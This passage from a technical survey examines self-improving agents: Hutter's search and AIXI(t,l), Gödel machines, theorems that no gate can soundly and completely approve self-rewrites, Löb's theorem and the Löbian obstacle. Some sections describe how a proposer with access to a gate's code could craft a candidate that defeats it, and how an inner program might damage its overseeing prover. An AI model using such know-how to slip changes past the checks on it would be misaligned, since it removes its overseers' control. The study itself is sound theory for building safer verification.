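The guarantee still holds because it is stated in terms of the proven bounds. Leaving out the constants, it allows C 300,000 steps based on Q's bound and 5,000,000 based on P's, and C finishes running Q well within both limits. Even a poor choice never runs longer than the proven bound that led C to choose it. Ranking programs by unproven estimates would lack this protection, because a program estimated to take 100 steps might run forever.

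P's exact running time is also a valid bound, so the list may include P paired with that bound. But to compute it, B has to run P with a tiny share of the processor. If the pair is 30 bits long, B needs about $10 \cdot 2^{30} \cdot 1{,}000 \approx 10^{13}$ steps to determine that P takes 1,000 steps, and C will have finished running Q long before then.

Ranking programs by their upper bounds therefore doesn't prove which one is faster. To prove that Q is faster than P, an agent would need a lower bound on P's running time that exceeds Q's upper bound. Hutter's algorithm never looks for lower bounds, so it only has to prove upper bounds, separately for each program. It avoids Blum's speed-up theorem, under which some problems have no fastest program, by ignoring every program that lacks a proof.

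*The program is still there* (2026) points out that Hutter's result gives an upper bound on the best algorithm's running time but no lower bound that applies to all algorithms, so it leaves open how much faster another method could be.

### AIXI(t,l): ranking by proven reward

Hutter had already applied a similar idea to agents. His AIXI(t,l), a computable relative of AIXI, compares all programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per cycle. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and a numerical rating of its own future, and AIXI(t,l) takes the action of the program with the highest rating. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the full construction.

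A program could give itself a huge rating, so AIXI(t,l) admits only programs that provably never overrate themselves. The proof must show that, in every cycle and after every possible history, the rating is at most the program's expected future reward under AIXI's weighted mixture of environments. A safe ranking uses upper bounds for running times and lower bounds for rewards.

Suitable programs exist. The best achievable value in AIXI's mixture is the limit of rising lower bounds that a program can compute. A candidate can compute these bounds for a fixed number of steps, then output the latest one as its rating, along with the corresponding action. This rating is always valid, and longer computations bring it closer to the optimum.

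The agent works as follows:

1. Before it starts acting, it goes through all strings of a chosen length $l_P$ and keeps those that prove some program's ratings valid.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits. If a program fails to produce an output within $t$ steps in some cycle, the agent stops it and sets its rating for that cycle to 0.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far and carries out the action with the highest rating.

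The set-up takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each later cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$. Schmidhuber gives the set-up time as $l_P \cdot 2^{l_P}$, which matches Hutter's earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The difference hardly matters in practice. With $l_P = 1{,}000$, $l = 100$ and $t$ equal to a million, the set-up takes roughly $10^{307}$ steps and each cycle about $10^{36}$. In Schmidhuber's lever example, a Gödel machine could prove that this set-up phase is worth abandoning.

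Hutter proves that AIXI(t,l) is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The qualifier "effectively" is needed because the theorem compares ratings rather than rewards. Suppose program X would earn 90 but has a justified rating of only 40, while program Y would earn 60 and has a rating of 55. AIXI(t,l) follows Y. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well but take unreasonably long to produce a high rating that justifies their actions.

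A high rating doesn't guarantee that the agent will earn that much. The rating describes what would happen if the same program stayed in control, but AIXI(t,l) chooses a program again in every cycle. Suppose X has a valid rating of 50 because of a ten-cycle plan. In the next cycle, X might output a rating of only 5, which is still valid because only overestimates are invalid. If Y's rating is 6, Y takes over and may not finish the plan. Hutter notes a version of this problem when he says that programs must be able to continue strategies that others started. He compares it to taking over another player's game of chess, which is usually harder than starting a new one.

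### Does a Gödel machine avoid these problems?

Schmidhuber presents the Gödel machine as an advance on both of Hutter's methods. He mainly objects that their theorem provers search for proofs by brute force and cannot improve themselves, so their huge constants, which $O()$-notation leaves out, never shrink. A Gödel machine may rewrite its prover, and its utility function can count every computation step.

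This makes it possible for the machine to reduce the huge constants but does not guarantee that it will. Schmidhuber writes that nothing "in principle" prevents the machine from finding and using drastic reductions of the constants, "if there is any" such improvement that it can prove. The machine also has to find the proof with its original searcher, whose own constant may be huge.

Much of the Gödel machine's initial advantage comes from how it searches rather than from its ability to rewrite itself. Suppose a proof technique with probability $2^{-30}$ outputs a 1,000-bit proof after running for a million steps. The Gödel machine's original searcher finds the proof within about $2 \times 10^{15}$ steps, whereas process A has to check about $10^{301}$ strings. But a designer could put the same searcher into process A and leave it fixed. The searcher also has no such advantage if no short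 technique produces the proof.

Another objection is that HSEARCH must prove programs correct on all inputs, even if the user only wants to factorise one particular number. A Gödel machine avoids this requirement because it needs to prove only what affects its utility. How much it gains depends on how often the problem comes up. An agent that calls a subroutine a million times with unpredictable inputs needs a general proof, and generality is also why the additive constant in HSEARCH's running time applies only once.

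Schmidhuber's remaining points are about scope. HSEARCH solves well-defined problems and cannot maximise expected reward. AIXI(t,l) can, but it requires a computably enumerable distribution over environments. A Gödel machine accepts any utility function that its designer can formalise. It has this wider scope from its first cycle, without having to find a proof. Usable axioms for such a utility function may still be hard to write.

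A Gödel machine can use HSEARCH as its initial problem solver. *POWERPLAY* explains that this makes the machine's performance asymptotically optimal even before its first rewrite. The machine's proof search slows HSEARCH by a constant factor. If HSEARCH gets 90% of the processor, for instance, the factor of 5 becomes about 5.6.

HSEARCH's optimality may be worthless to a machine with a limited life, and a rewrite could then be comparatively easy to justify. Suppose the machine has $10^{12}$ steps left. Process A would get at most $10^{11}$ of them, too few to check all strings of up to 40 bits. If the machine can prove that none of the strings within reach is a useful proof, it can conclude that HSEARCH will only run $p^*$ in rounds. Running $p^*$ directly then gives the same outputs up to 3.75 times as fast. The proof searcher still has to find this argument within its own share of the $10^{12}$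 steps.

### Later variants

Hutter suggests replacing the brute-force enumeration in process A with a better theorem prover. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), a model that describes the solution in $\Delta$ fewer bits makes universal search $2^\Delta$ times as fast. If a learned prover could encode a 1,000-bit proof in 50 bits, the search would become about $10^{286}$ times as fast, and the additive constant could fall to a feasible size. The prover would need suitable experience, and it might give a longer code to a proof unlike anything in its training.

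More speculatively, Hutter proposes using "transparent" proofs, which can be exponentially faster to check. He expects this to reduce the constants to their logarithms. But most of $c_p$ comes from the number of candidate proofs, which faster checking doesn't by itself reduce.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) merges the three processes into one loop, with a time limit $t$ that doubles after each pass. Each pass writes out proofs of up to $\log_2 t$ bits, computes the time bounds of any programs the proofs establish, and runs the program with the best bound for up to $t$ steps. Chedid derives a running time of $O(l^2) \cdot t_p(x)$ for a proof of $l$ bits, with no additive constant.

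The constant disappears only because the derivation assumes that the loop stops by the time $t$ reaches $t_p(x)$. If $t_p(x)$ is a million, the loop has by then looked only at proofs of fewer than 20 bits. To write out a 1,000-bit proof in full, it needs a step limit of about $1{,}000 \cdot 2^{1000}$, or $10^{304}$, so the search still takes exponential time. Unlike Hutter's algorithm, Chedid's loop doesn't run the original program while it searches, so it produces no answer until it has found a proof.

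Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes AIXI(t,l)'s limits on computation time and program length. AIXI(t,l) needs a time limit because some programs never stop, so Katayama models the environment in a programming language in which every program stops. Without a length limit, the agent has to add up contributions from infinitely many programs. It can do this because it computes each action's value digit by digit, to any precision, and never has to revise a digit.

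This agent computes the values of actions and compares them instead of searching for proofs. Katayama's theorems concern whether it can do this at all, not how long it takes. The remaining difficulty is that, although the agent will eventually reach a precision that separates two different values, it may go on computing digits forever if the values are exactly equal. Katayama solves this by adding random digits to the far end of each environment's prior probability, so that an exact tie between actions has probability zero.

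## Improvements that no procedure can recognise

Katayama's agent only has to deal with programs that stop. An agent that considers arbitrary rewrites of its own code has no guarantee that they will stop, so it may be unable to tell an improvement from a failure, even though it only has to rank the two programs.

Moser and colleagues show this with a simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. An acceptance gate reads the code of the current program $p$ and a candidate $q$, always stops, and accepts or rejects $q$. The gate is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than $p$, and complete if it accepts every such candidate.

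### A candidate that does the opposite

Their Theorem 1 is that no gate is both sound and complete. Suppose that some gate $V$ were both, and let $p$ be a program that just outputs 0. Now consider a candidate $q$ that works as follows:

1. It runs $V$ on the pair $(p, q)$.
2. If $V$ accepts, $q$ outputs 0.
3. If $V$ rejects, $q$ outputs 1.

If $V$ accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement, so $V$ is not sound. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement, so $V$ is not complete. The candidate $q$ has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

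The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take two different values, such as expected reward in a given environment. The candidate $q$ behaves like a known low-scoring program if the gate accepts it and like a known high-scoring one if the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore wrong about $q$ even if the two known programs earn 1 and 1,000,000.

Theorem 1 is close to a much older result, Rice's theorem, which covers properties of a program's behaviour, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can decide such a property for every program. For a fixed $p$, "scores higher than $p$" is such a property.

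The halting problem also shows this. For any program $M$, let $q_M$ be the program that runs $M$ and then outputs 1. It improves on $p$ exactly when $M$ stops, so a sound and complete gate would solve the halting problem. Since $q_M$ doesn't refer to the gate, preventing candidates from reading the gate's code would not make such a gate possible. Moser and colleagues add an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate. A proposer with access to the gate's code could write this candidate.

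### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

Theorem 2 also rules out a searcher that only has to find one improvement whenever its list of proposals contains one, rather than classify every candidate. This holds if the searcher must always stop and may return only proposals from the list, even if it can read the code that generates them.

The proof uses a list whose first entry is a candidate $q$ and whose other entries are all $p$, a program that scores 0. The candidate runs the searcher on this list and outputs 0 if the searcher picks $q$ and 1 otherwise. So if the searcher picks $q$, it has picked a program that is no improvement on $p$; otherwise, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

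A searcher that can run forever can do better. If the agent knows that $p$ scores 0, it can run all the proposals in parallel and return the first one that outputs 1. This search finds an improvement whenever there is one and never returns anything else, but it may never stop if there is none. A Gödel machine's proof searcher can also run for the machine's whole life, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it, but the machine still has no general way to tell when to give up.

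Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts any other candidate with probability at most 1/3. If the gate always stops, only finitely many sequences of tosses are possible for a given pair of programs. With at most ten tosses, for example, there are at most 1,024. A program that tosses no coins could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

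*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers gates that can make errors as they judge an endless series of proposals. It requires a gate's probabilities of accepting unsafe changes to have a finite sum and its probabilities of accepting good ones to have an infinite sum. A gate with a constant false acceptance rate above zero fails the first requirement, however low the rate.

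Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to write the candidate in Theorem 1, although the attacker may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The candidate exists whether or not anyone writes it, so the gate still isn't both sound and complete. A gate with a memory still misjudges some candidate in each state, but the candidate differs between states. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not just a program.

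### What time limits restore

Real gates use time limits, and Theorem 3 shows that these can restore both guarantees for a bounded score. A program's bounded score is 1 if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps and 0 otherwise. The searcher has a fixed number of proposals to consider and a limited number of steps to generate each one. It scores $p$, then generates and scores the proposals in turn, and returns the first that beats $p$.

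This searcher always stops. It returns only programs with a higher bounded score, and it finds one if the proposals include one and can all be generated in time. With 100 proposals and a limit of a million steps for each generation and each test, it needs at most 201 million steps, not counting bookkeeping.

The self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher runs candidates for up to $T$ steps each, so the candidate can't finish running it within its own $T$ steps and scores 0. The limits can depend on the current program and the source of the proposals, provided the gate can calculate them in advance. Moser and colleagues formalised all three theorems in Lean.

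The result also extends to agents in an environment with finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and a time limit on each step. If all probabilities and rewards are fractions, the gate can calculate each agent's expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the guarantee may be useless in practice. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour beyond these limits, where the true score can fall while the bounded score rises.

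### What a gate that demands proofs misses

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects every modification is sound. A gate that requires a proof of improvement is also sound if its axioms and rules prove only true statements. Unlike the gate that rejects everything, it can let an agent improve.

But such a gate must miss infinitely many true improvements. A program could list every pair of old and new programs that the gate would ever accept, by going through all possible proofs. No program can list every pair in which the new program really is better, because that would require recognising every old program that never outputs 1. If the gate missed only finitely many of these pairs, adding them to its list by hand would produce the impossible complete list.

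The difficulty with this score comes entirely from the old program. Running the new program is enough to show that it outputs 1, but showing that the old one never will may require a proof that doesn't exist. For example, the old program might search for a contradiction in the gate's own axioms and output 1 if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, this program runs forever and scores 0, so a program that outputs 1 immediately is an improvement.

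To accept the replacement, the gate would need a proof that its axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The gate therefore rejects every improvement on the old program, however obvious. A Gödel machine can have the same problem with the right-hand side of its target theorem, which requires an upper bound on what the current software will achieve.

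### Ties that no computation can settle

Sometimes the agent can't rank two utilities even though both are computable, meaning that some program can approximate each one to any requested precision. As with Katayama's agent, closer approximations eventually show that two values differ if they do, but never show that they are equal.

The agent can prove some ties in other ways, for instance when two programs are identical. To see that no procedure can settle every case, take any program $M$ and define a number $x_M$:

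$$x_M = \begin{cases} 2^{-n} & \text{if } M \text{ stops after exactly } n \text{ steps,} \\ 0 & \text{if } M \text{ never stops.} \end{cases}$$

This number is computable. If $M$ is still running after $n$ steps, then $x_M$ lies between 0 and $2^{-n}$, so the agent can compute $x_M$ to any precision by running $M$ for long enough. But an option worth $\tfrac12 + x_M$ is better than an option worth $\tfrac12$ only if $M$ stops. A procedure that could always determine whether the first option is better or equal would solve the halting problem.

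If both utilities are computable, approximation can eventually confirm the strict version of the target theorem, $Q^1 > Q^2$, whenever it is true. The relaxed version, $Q^1 \ge Q^2$, also permits switches when the utilities are equal, but approximation can't confirm the inequality in those cases.

A gate can avoid endless calculation by requiring a minimum gain, as Moser and colleagues suggest. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 and the gate calculates each utility to within 0.002, so the calculated difference is off by at most 0.004. If the gate accepts only calculated differences of at least 0.014, every accepted gain is at least 0.01. The gate always stops and always accepts gains of 0.018 or more, but it rejects every gain below 0.01.

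A similar problem affects the first premise of a speed-up proof, that the old and new code return the same outputs. Suppose both programs always stop. An agent that tries inputs one by one will eventually find an input on which they differ, if there is one, but will search forever if they are equivalent. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows that a finite set of tests can settle the question when the agent knows enough about the programs.

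In one of its examples, each program adds up a chosen subset of an input's last three binary digits and reports whether the sum is odd. Any two such programs that agree on the inputs 1, 2 and 4 agree on every input. Agreement on 3, 5 and 6 is not enough. A program that adds the last two digits and one that reads only the third digit from the end agree on all three, but differ on the input 1. No procedure can always supply a sufficient set of tests for an arbitrary pair of programs, though using such a set is easy.

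### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program. Weisstein's *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* gives a version in which, for some yes-or-no question about numbers, every program with running time $T(x)$ can be replaced by another program with running time on the order of $\log T(x)$. If the first program takes $2^{1000}$ steps on a large input, the second takes roughly 1,000, and the second can be replaced by a faster one in the same way.

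The speedup can't continue forever on any single input, because a running time is a whole number of steps. The successive programs must therefore become faster only at larger and larger inputs. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, reports the objection that a program that is faster only on inputs beyond $10^{1000}$ is worthless in practice.

His version of the proof defines a function by going through a list of all programs. Whenever a program would calculate the function too quickly, the definition sets a value that differs from the program's answer and crosses the program off. The programs near the start of the list take the most time to track. A faster method ignores the first $u$ programs and uses a stored table of the values they affect. The table is finite because each program affects at most one value. A larger $u$ saves more time.

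No general procedure can determine which of the first $u$ programs the definition will ever cross off, so the required length of the table is unknown. The faster program can instead store only the number of programs the definition will cross off, which is between 0 and $u$. For $u = 10$, this gives 11 candidates of about the same speed, of which one is correct and the others are each wrong on at most 10 inputs.

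A procedure that always picked the correct candidate could turn any program for the function into a faster one. Blum proved in 1971 that no procedure can do this when the required speed-up is large enough. He also showed that a procedure can find faster programs for such functions if the programs may give wrong answers on finitely many inputs. Requiring exactly the same outputs, as a speed-up proof does, makes the faster programs impossible to find systematically.

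### Short theorems with enormous proofs

A true comparison may have a proof that is far too long to use. Gödel stated in 1936 that some theorems have much shorter proofs in a stronger system. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, explains the result for a series of systems that begins with ordinary arithmetic, each allowing more abstract objects than the one before. No computable function of a theorem's proof length in one system gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof in the system below for every theorem that both can prove. Gödel never published a proof, but other logicians proved versions of the claim. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for ordinary arithmetic notation with length measured in steps, as Gödel measured it.

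Suppose the program that searches for a contradiction now stops after checking all proofs of up to $n$ symbols. The axioms are enough to prove that it will find nothing, so the gate can in principle accept a replacement. But results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, which Buss summarises, show that such a proof needs at least on the order of $n/(\log n)^2$ symbols. For $n = 10^{100}$, which takes only a few symbols to write, the proof needs at least about $10^{95}$ symbols, ignoring constant factors.

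Running that program to the end would take even longer than writing out the proof. In other cases, running a program is faster than proving what it outputs. Suppose a program $d$ runs the agent's proof searcher for $N$ steps, looking for a proof that $d$ outputs 1. If it finds one, $d$ outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. If the axioms are consistent and can describe each step of a computation, the searcher can't find the proof in time, because $d$ would then output 0 and the axioms could prove both that it outputs 1 and that it outputs 0. So $d$ outputs 1. Running $d$ shows this in roughly $N$ steps, while the searcher needs more than $N$ steps to prove it.

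Schmidhuber allows for such cases by letting a proof technique run a program and record its output as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn what it will do. But the searcher still has to reach that technique. If the technique has probability $2^{-18}$, the bound allows the search to take up to about a million times as long as running the technique.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of at most $n$ symbols, a question that is still open. He stated that the time must grow at least in proportion to $n$, which Buss later proved, and he thought that growth in proportion to $n$ or $n^2$ was entirely possible. With $n^2$, deciding whether there is a proof of at most 1,000 symbols would take a million steps, times some constant. Either growth rate would imply that P = NP.

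### Schmidhuber's reply

When asked whether Rice's and Blum's theorems cause problems for the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber answers "Not at all". The machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove, but it can still use the others. This keeps it from making unjustified changes, but Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments and with some utility functions, the machine can never prove a target theorem. It would then never change its initial software, and would waste all the time it spent searching for proofs. Theorem 4.1 would still hold, because it only covers switches that the machine makes.

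Schmidhuber concedes that perhaps only improvements that are "trivial" in Rice's extreme sense are provable, but adds that scientists regularly prove such results and find them useful. He could have conceded less, because Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs but doesn't prevent an agent from proving that one particular subroutine is faster than another.

His other reply is that a machine with a limited life faces only a limited number of events. If it has $10^{12}$ steps left, all that matters is what a program does within those steps, not whether it runs forever. A speed-up that begins at inputs of $10^{1000}$ is also useless to it. This makes Blum's endless series of faster programs irrelevant, along with many of the cases behind Rice's theorem. But Schmidhuber accepts that a realistic machine still can't benefit from improvements it can't prove within its limits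 of time and memory.

Undecidable ties can occur even in a finite life. Suppose the machine has one cycle left and must choose between a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ and the same reward with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_M$. Deciding whether the second option is strictly better requires deciding whether $M$ ever stops. The designer can exclude such cases by allowing only fractions that the axioms state explicitly, but this also limits the environments the machine can describe.

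Schmidhuber adds that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This is too strong if "proof" means a proof from the machine's own axioms. People who believe that those axioms are consistent would replace a program that searches them for a contradiction. If they added the axioms' consistency as a new axiom, the machine could also prove that the replacement is an improvement. But if the enlarged set of axioms is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency either, so the machine still couldn't replace a program that searches the enlarged set for a contradiction.

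## Whether the agent can trust its faster successor

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher with a faster one will later act on whatever the new searcher proves. To show that the switch is worthwhile, the machine has to show that those actions will be good. It cannot simply argue that the new searcher accepts only valid proofs and that anything with a valid proof is true, because a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 implies that a consistent system cannot prove the second claim about itself.

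### What a system can prove about its own proofs

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may take a certain action once it has verified a sentence $A$. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system $S$, and the assistant reports a proof of $A$. The machine now knows that $A$ has a proof in $S$, but it can't infer $A$ from that fact. It has to check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

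The machine can have the same problem with its own reasoning. A short argument may show that $S$ has an astronomically long proof of $A$. The machine then knows that it could prove $A$ with enough time, but it still can't act.

Let $\Box A$ stand for the statement that $A$ has a proof in $S$. The missing step is $\Box A \to A$. Löb's theorem, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states for ordinary arithmetic, is

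$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } (\Box A \to A), \text{ then } S \text{ proves } A.$$

The system can therefore prove "if $A$ has a proof, then $A$" only when it also proves $A$. If it proved this for every sentence, it would prove every sentence and so be inconsistent. When $A$ is 0 = 1, $\Box A \to A$ means that $S$ is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of this result.

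The proof uses a sentence $L$ that states "if $L$ has a proof, then $A$". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that $S$ proves $\Box A \to A$. Then $S$ can reason as follows:

1. Suppose $L$ has a proof. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so $S$ also proves that $L$ has a proof.
2. $L$ states that if $L$ has a proof, then $A$. Since $S$ proves both $L$ and "$L$ has a proof", it proves $A$.
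3. By the assumption, if $A$ has a proof, then $A$ is true. So $A$ is true.
4. These steps show that if $L$ has a proof, then $A$. That is exactly what $L$ states, so $S$ has now proved $L$.
5. Since $L$ has a proof, $S$ can prove that it has one, and $A$ follows.

The argument uses only a few properties of $\Box$. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the theorem also holds if $\Box$ means "the agent knows that", as long as knowledge has those properties.

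Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid the theorem either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded version for a statement $\varphi(k)$ about a number $k$. Suppose a system proves that, for every $k$ above some threshold, $\varphi(k)$ is true if it has a proof of length at most $k$. Then $\varphi(k)$ has such a proof for every sufficiently large $k$. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the resulting proof can be than the proof of the assumption.

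### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents act only after proving that an action achieves a fixed goal, and one possible action is to build a successor that works the same way. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), each agent in a chain of successors can prove that the next agent's formal system is consistent only if that system is weaker than its own. An agent that kept improving its code would therefore be able to prove fewer theorems after each change.

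These agents don't maximise expected utility, whereas a Gödel machine compares expected utilities. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a design closer to Schmidhuber's. Their agent has a default action and an untrusted component, the suggester. The suggester may propose another action, with a proof in some system $T$ that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

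Anyone who believes the theorems of $T$ can see that this agent never does worse than its default. But suppose the agent is considering becoming a successor of the same design. Its present default is worth 50, and it can prove that the successor's default is worth 60. The agent could approve the successor if it always took its default, but the successor may instead take an action that it has proved to be worth at least 60. To rule out that this action is really worth 0, the agent needs to know that if $T$ proves such a comparison, the comparison is true. The successor's ability to find further improvements therefore prevents the agent from approving it.

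Adding the missing step to $T$ as an axiom would make $T$ inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that, by Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, so the verifier could accept anything.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent that by default remains a Gödel machine, so its own future proofs affect both sides of the target theorem. If the axioms are inconsistent, the new machine (on the left side) might adopt a harmful rewrite, but the present machine (on the right side) might use the same inconsistency to "prove" the value of a rewrite that happens to be the best possible one. They conclude that the machine can't prove that any option is strictly better than continuing, because it can't rule out that continuing would lead to this best rewrite.

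This conclusion is too strong for some cases. In Schmidhuber's lever example, switching brings the maximum reward sooner than continuing could, and no later rewrite can earn more than the maximum, so switching is better whether or not the searcher's future proofs are sound. The obstacle arises only when those proofs could change which option is better.

Schmidhuber says that the proof of a first rewrite also covers the later ones. This is correct if the axioms are true, but Löb's theorem makes it hard for the machine to find such a proof.

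### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares also show that unlimited trust in a successor can lead to an obviously bad decision. Suppose an agent's only goal is for someone to press a button, at any time. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed. Either way the goal is achieved, so the agent concludes that it doesn't need to press the button now. Every later version reasons in the same way, and the button is never pressed.

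Each version relies on the next version's proof, which relies on the proof of the version after that, and so on without end. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids this mistake because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't conclude from "my successor will have a proof" that the button will be pressed, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Any solution to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

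In this form, the paradox requires an unlimited future and a rule that, like the relaxed target theorem, accepts ties. If the agent knows that it will stop after 100 steps, the last version can't leave the task to a successor, so waiting until then does no harm. A rule that requires a strict improvement also blocks the argument, since pressing the button later is no better than pressing it now. But a small reward for waiting restores the paradox. If pressing the button at step $n$ is worth $n/(n+1)$, waiting one more step always seems strictly better, and an agent that always waits gets nothing.

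### Whether a speed-up needs this trust

A speed-up seems to need less trust than other rewrites. In a mailing-list exchange on "A difficulty with AI reflectivity", the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested a rule for replacing the Gödel machine's verifier, the part that checks proofs. The designer would choose axioms that let the machine justify a new verifier only by proving that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster (quoted in Yudkowsky's 2004 reply).

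Whether two verifiers accept the same proofs is a question about two programs, so the machine may be able to answer it without assuming that the accepted theorems are true. Doubts about the axioms then seem to cancel, as the unknown reward $R$ did in the earlier example, because the old verifier would accept any false theorem that the new one accepts.

The doubts cancel completely if the faster subroutine belongs to the problem solver and the proof search continues exactly as before, because both futures then contain the same rewrites, good or bad, at the same times. They don't cancel if the proof search itself becomes faster, because the machine then reaches the same theorems at different times.

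Suppose the machine has $10^{12}$ steps left, and its axioms contain an undetected error that allows a proof in favour of erasing useful code. The old searcher would need $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ steps to find this proof, so the machine would never act on it. A searcher that produces the same theorems in the same order, but twice as fast, would find the proof after $7.5 \times 10^{11}$ steps, and the machine would run without the code for its last $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ steps.

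If the axioms are true, no such proof exists, but the machine must establish this before relying on it. The premise that extra time never lowers expected utility therefore implicitly assumes that the machine can trust itself, because reaching a theorem sooner helps only if acting on the theorem is good.

Stopping the new searcher at the point where the old one would have run out of time doesn't remove the problem. If the old searcher would have led to a harmful rewrite after $8 \times 10^{11}$ steps, the new one leads to the same rewrite after $4 \times 10^{11}$, and the harm lasts three times as long.

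The machine could instead delay each rewrite until the old searcher would have found it, and give the saved steps to the problem solver. If the extra problem solving doesn't affect the search, the two futures again contain the same rewrites at the same times. The machine then only has to prove that more problem solving is useful. But it doesn't find improvements any sooner, and finding them sooner is the main reason to speed up a proof searcher.

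For some replacements, the machine can't even prove that the outputs are the same. Peter van Emde Boas noticed this about Hutter's algorithm, which runs the program with the best proven time bound, and Hutter reports it in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The algorithm gives the same outputs as the original program if its proof system is sound. But an inconsistent system would also prove that the original is equivalent to a program that immediately prints a wrong answer. On any input that takes the original long enough, the algorithm would find this proof and run the wrong program. A proof that the algorithm is always right would therefore show that the system is consistent, and a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

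A Gödel machine with the same axioms could approve a particular sorting program that Hutter's algorithm might select, because that program's behavior doesn't depend on future proofs. But it could not prove that replacing its present sorting program with Hutter's algorithm itself would leave every output unchanged. It also can't prove in general that a faster searcher would reach only truths if it accepted a short proof of $\Box A$ instead of a long proof of $A$, even though this shortcut could save an enormous amount of time.

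### Keeping the prover fixed

The simplest way around the obstacle is to divide the agent into an outer prover and an inner program. The outer prover looks for proofs that a new inner program would earn more than the current one. Because the outer prover never changes, it never has to approve its own successor. If it compares the two inner programs as though each would run unchanged for the rest of the agent's life, its own future proofs don't affect either side of the comparison.

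The main disadvantage is that the prover never gets any faster, so the agent gives up the large savings possible with a better proof searcher. The comparison also leaves out later replacements, so the prover may accept a small improvement that uses up the resources needed for a larger one. If the new inner program makes its own rewrites on the basis of proofs, the question of whether to trust a successor arises again. The designer also has to protect the prover from the inner program, which might control a robot that could damage the computer they both run on.

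Yudkowsky suggested a less restrictive division that lets the machine rewrite its verifier, but only under separate rules from the rest of its code. Dai's requirement that the new verifier accept the same proofs could serve as such a rule. It would let the verifier become faster, but the designer, not the machine, would be assuming that faster proving is good. Dai accepted that his version would miss many improvements and that the machine could not repair faulty axioms.

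Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone knew which axioms would work. He compared an exact shortcut to alpha-beta search, which finds the same moves in a game as a full search while examining fewer positions. He thought it was a different kind of problem to prove that a shortcut is usually right and that the time it saves makes up for its errors. He knew of no formal system for proving such facts about the expected utility of a theorem prover.

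*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a practical system whose agents can rewrite their own code but can't change the separate program that rechecks every proof in Lean. This program ignores an agent's report of success and checks the proof against the original task. It also rejects commands that would let the agent substitute an unrelated theorem. The checker prevents false claims of success on mathematical tasks, but it doesn't prove that a change to an agent's code is an improvement.

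### Trust that changes with each rewrite

Another approach lets the prover change but uses a different formal system each time. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC as $T_0$. The system $T_1$ adds axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ does the same for $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$. After seven rewrites, the agent has reached $T_0$ and can't justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares count continuing unchanged as a rewrite into an identical agent, so the levels can run out even if the agent never changes.

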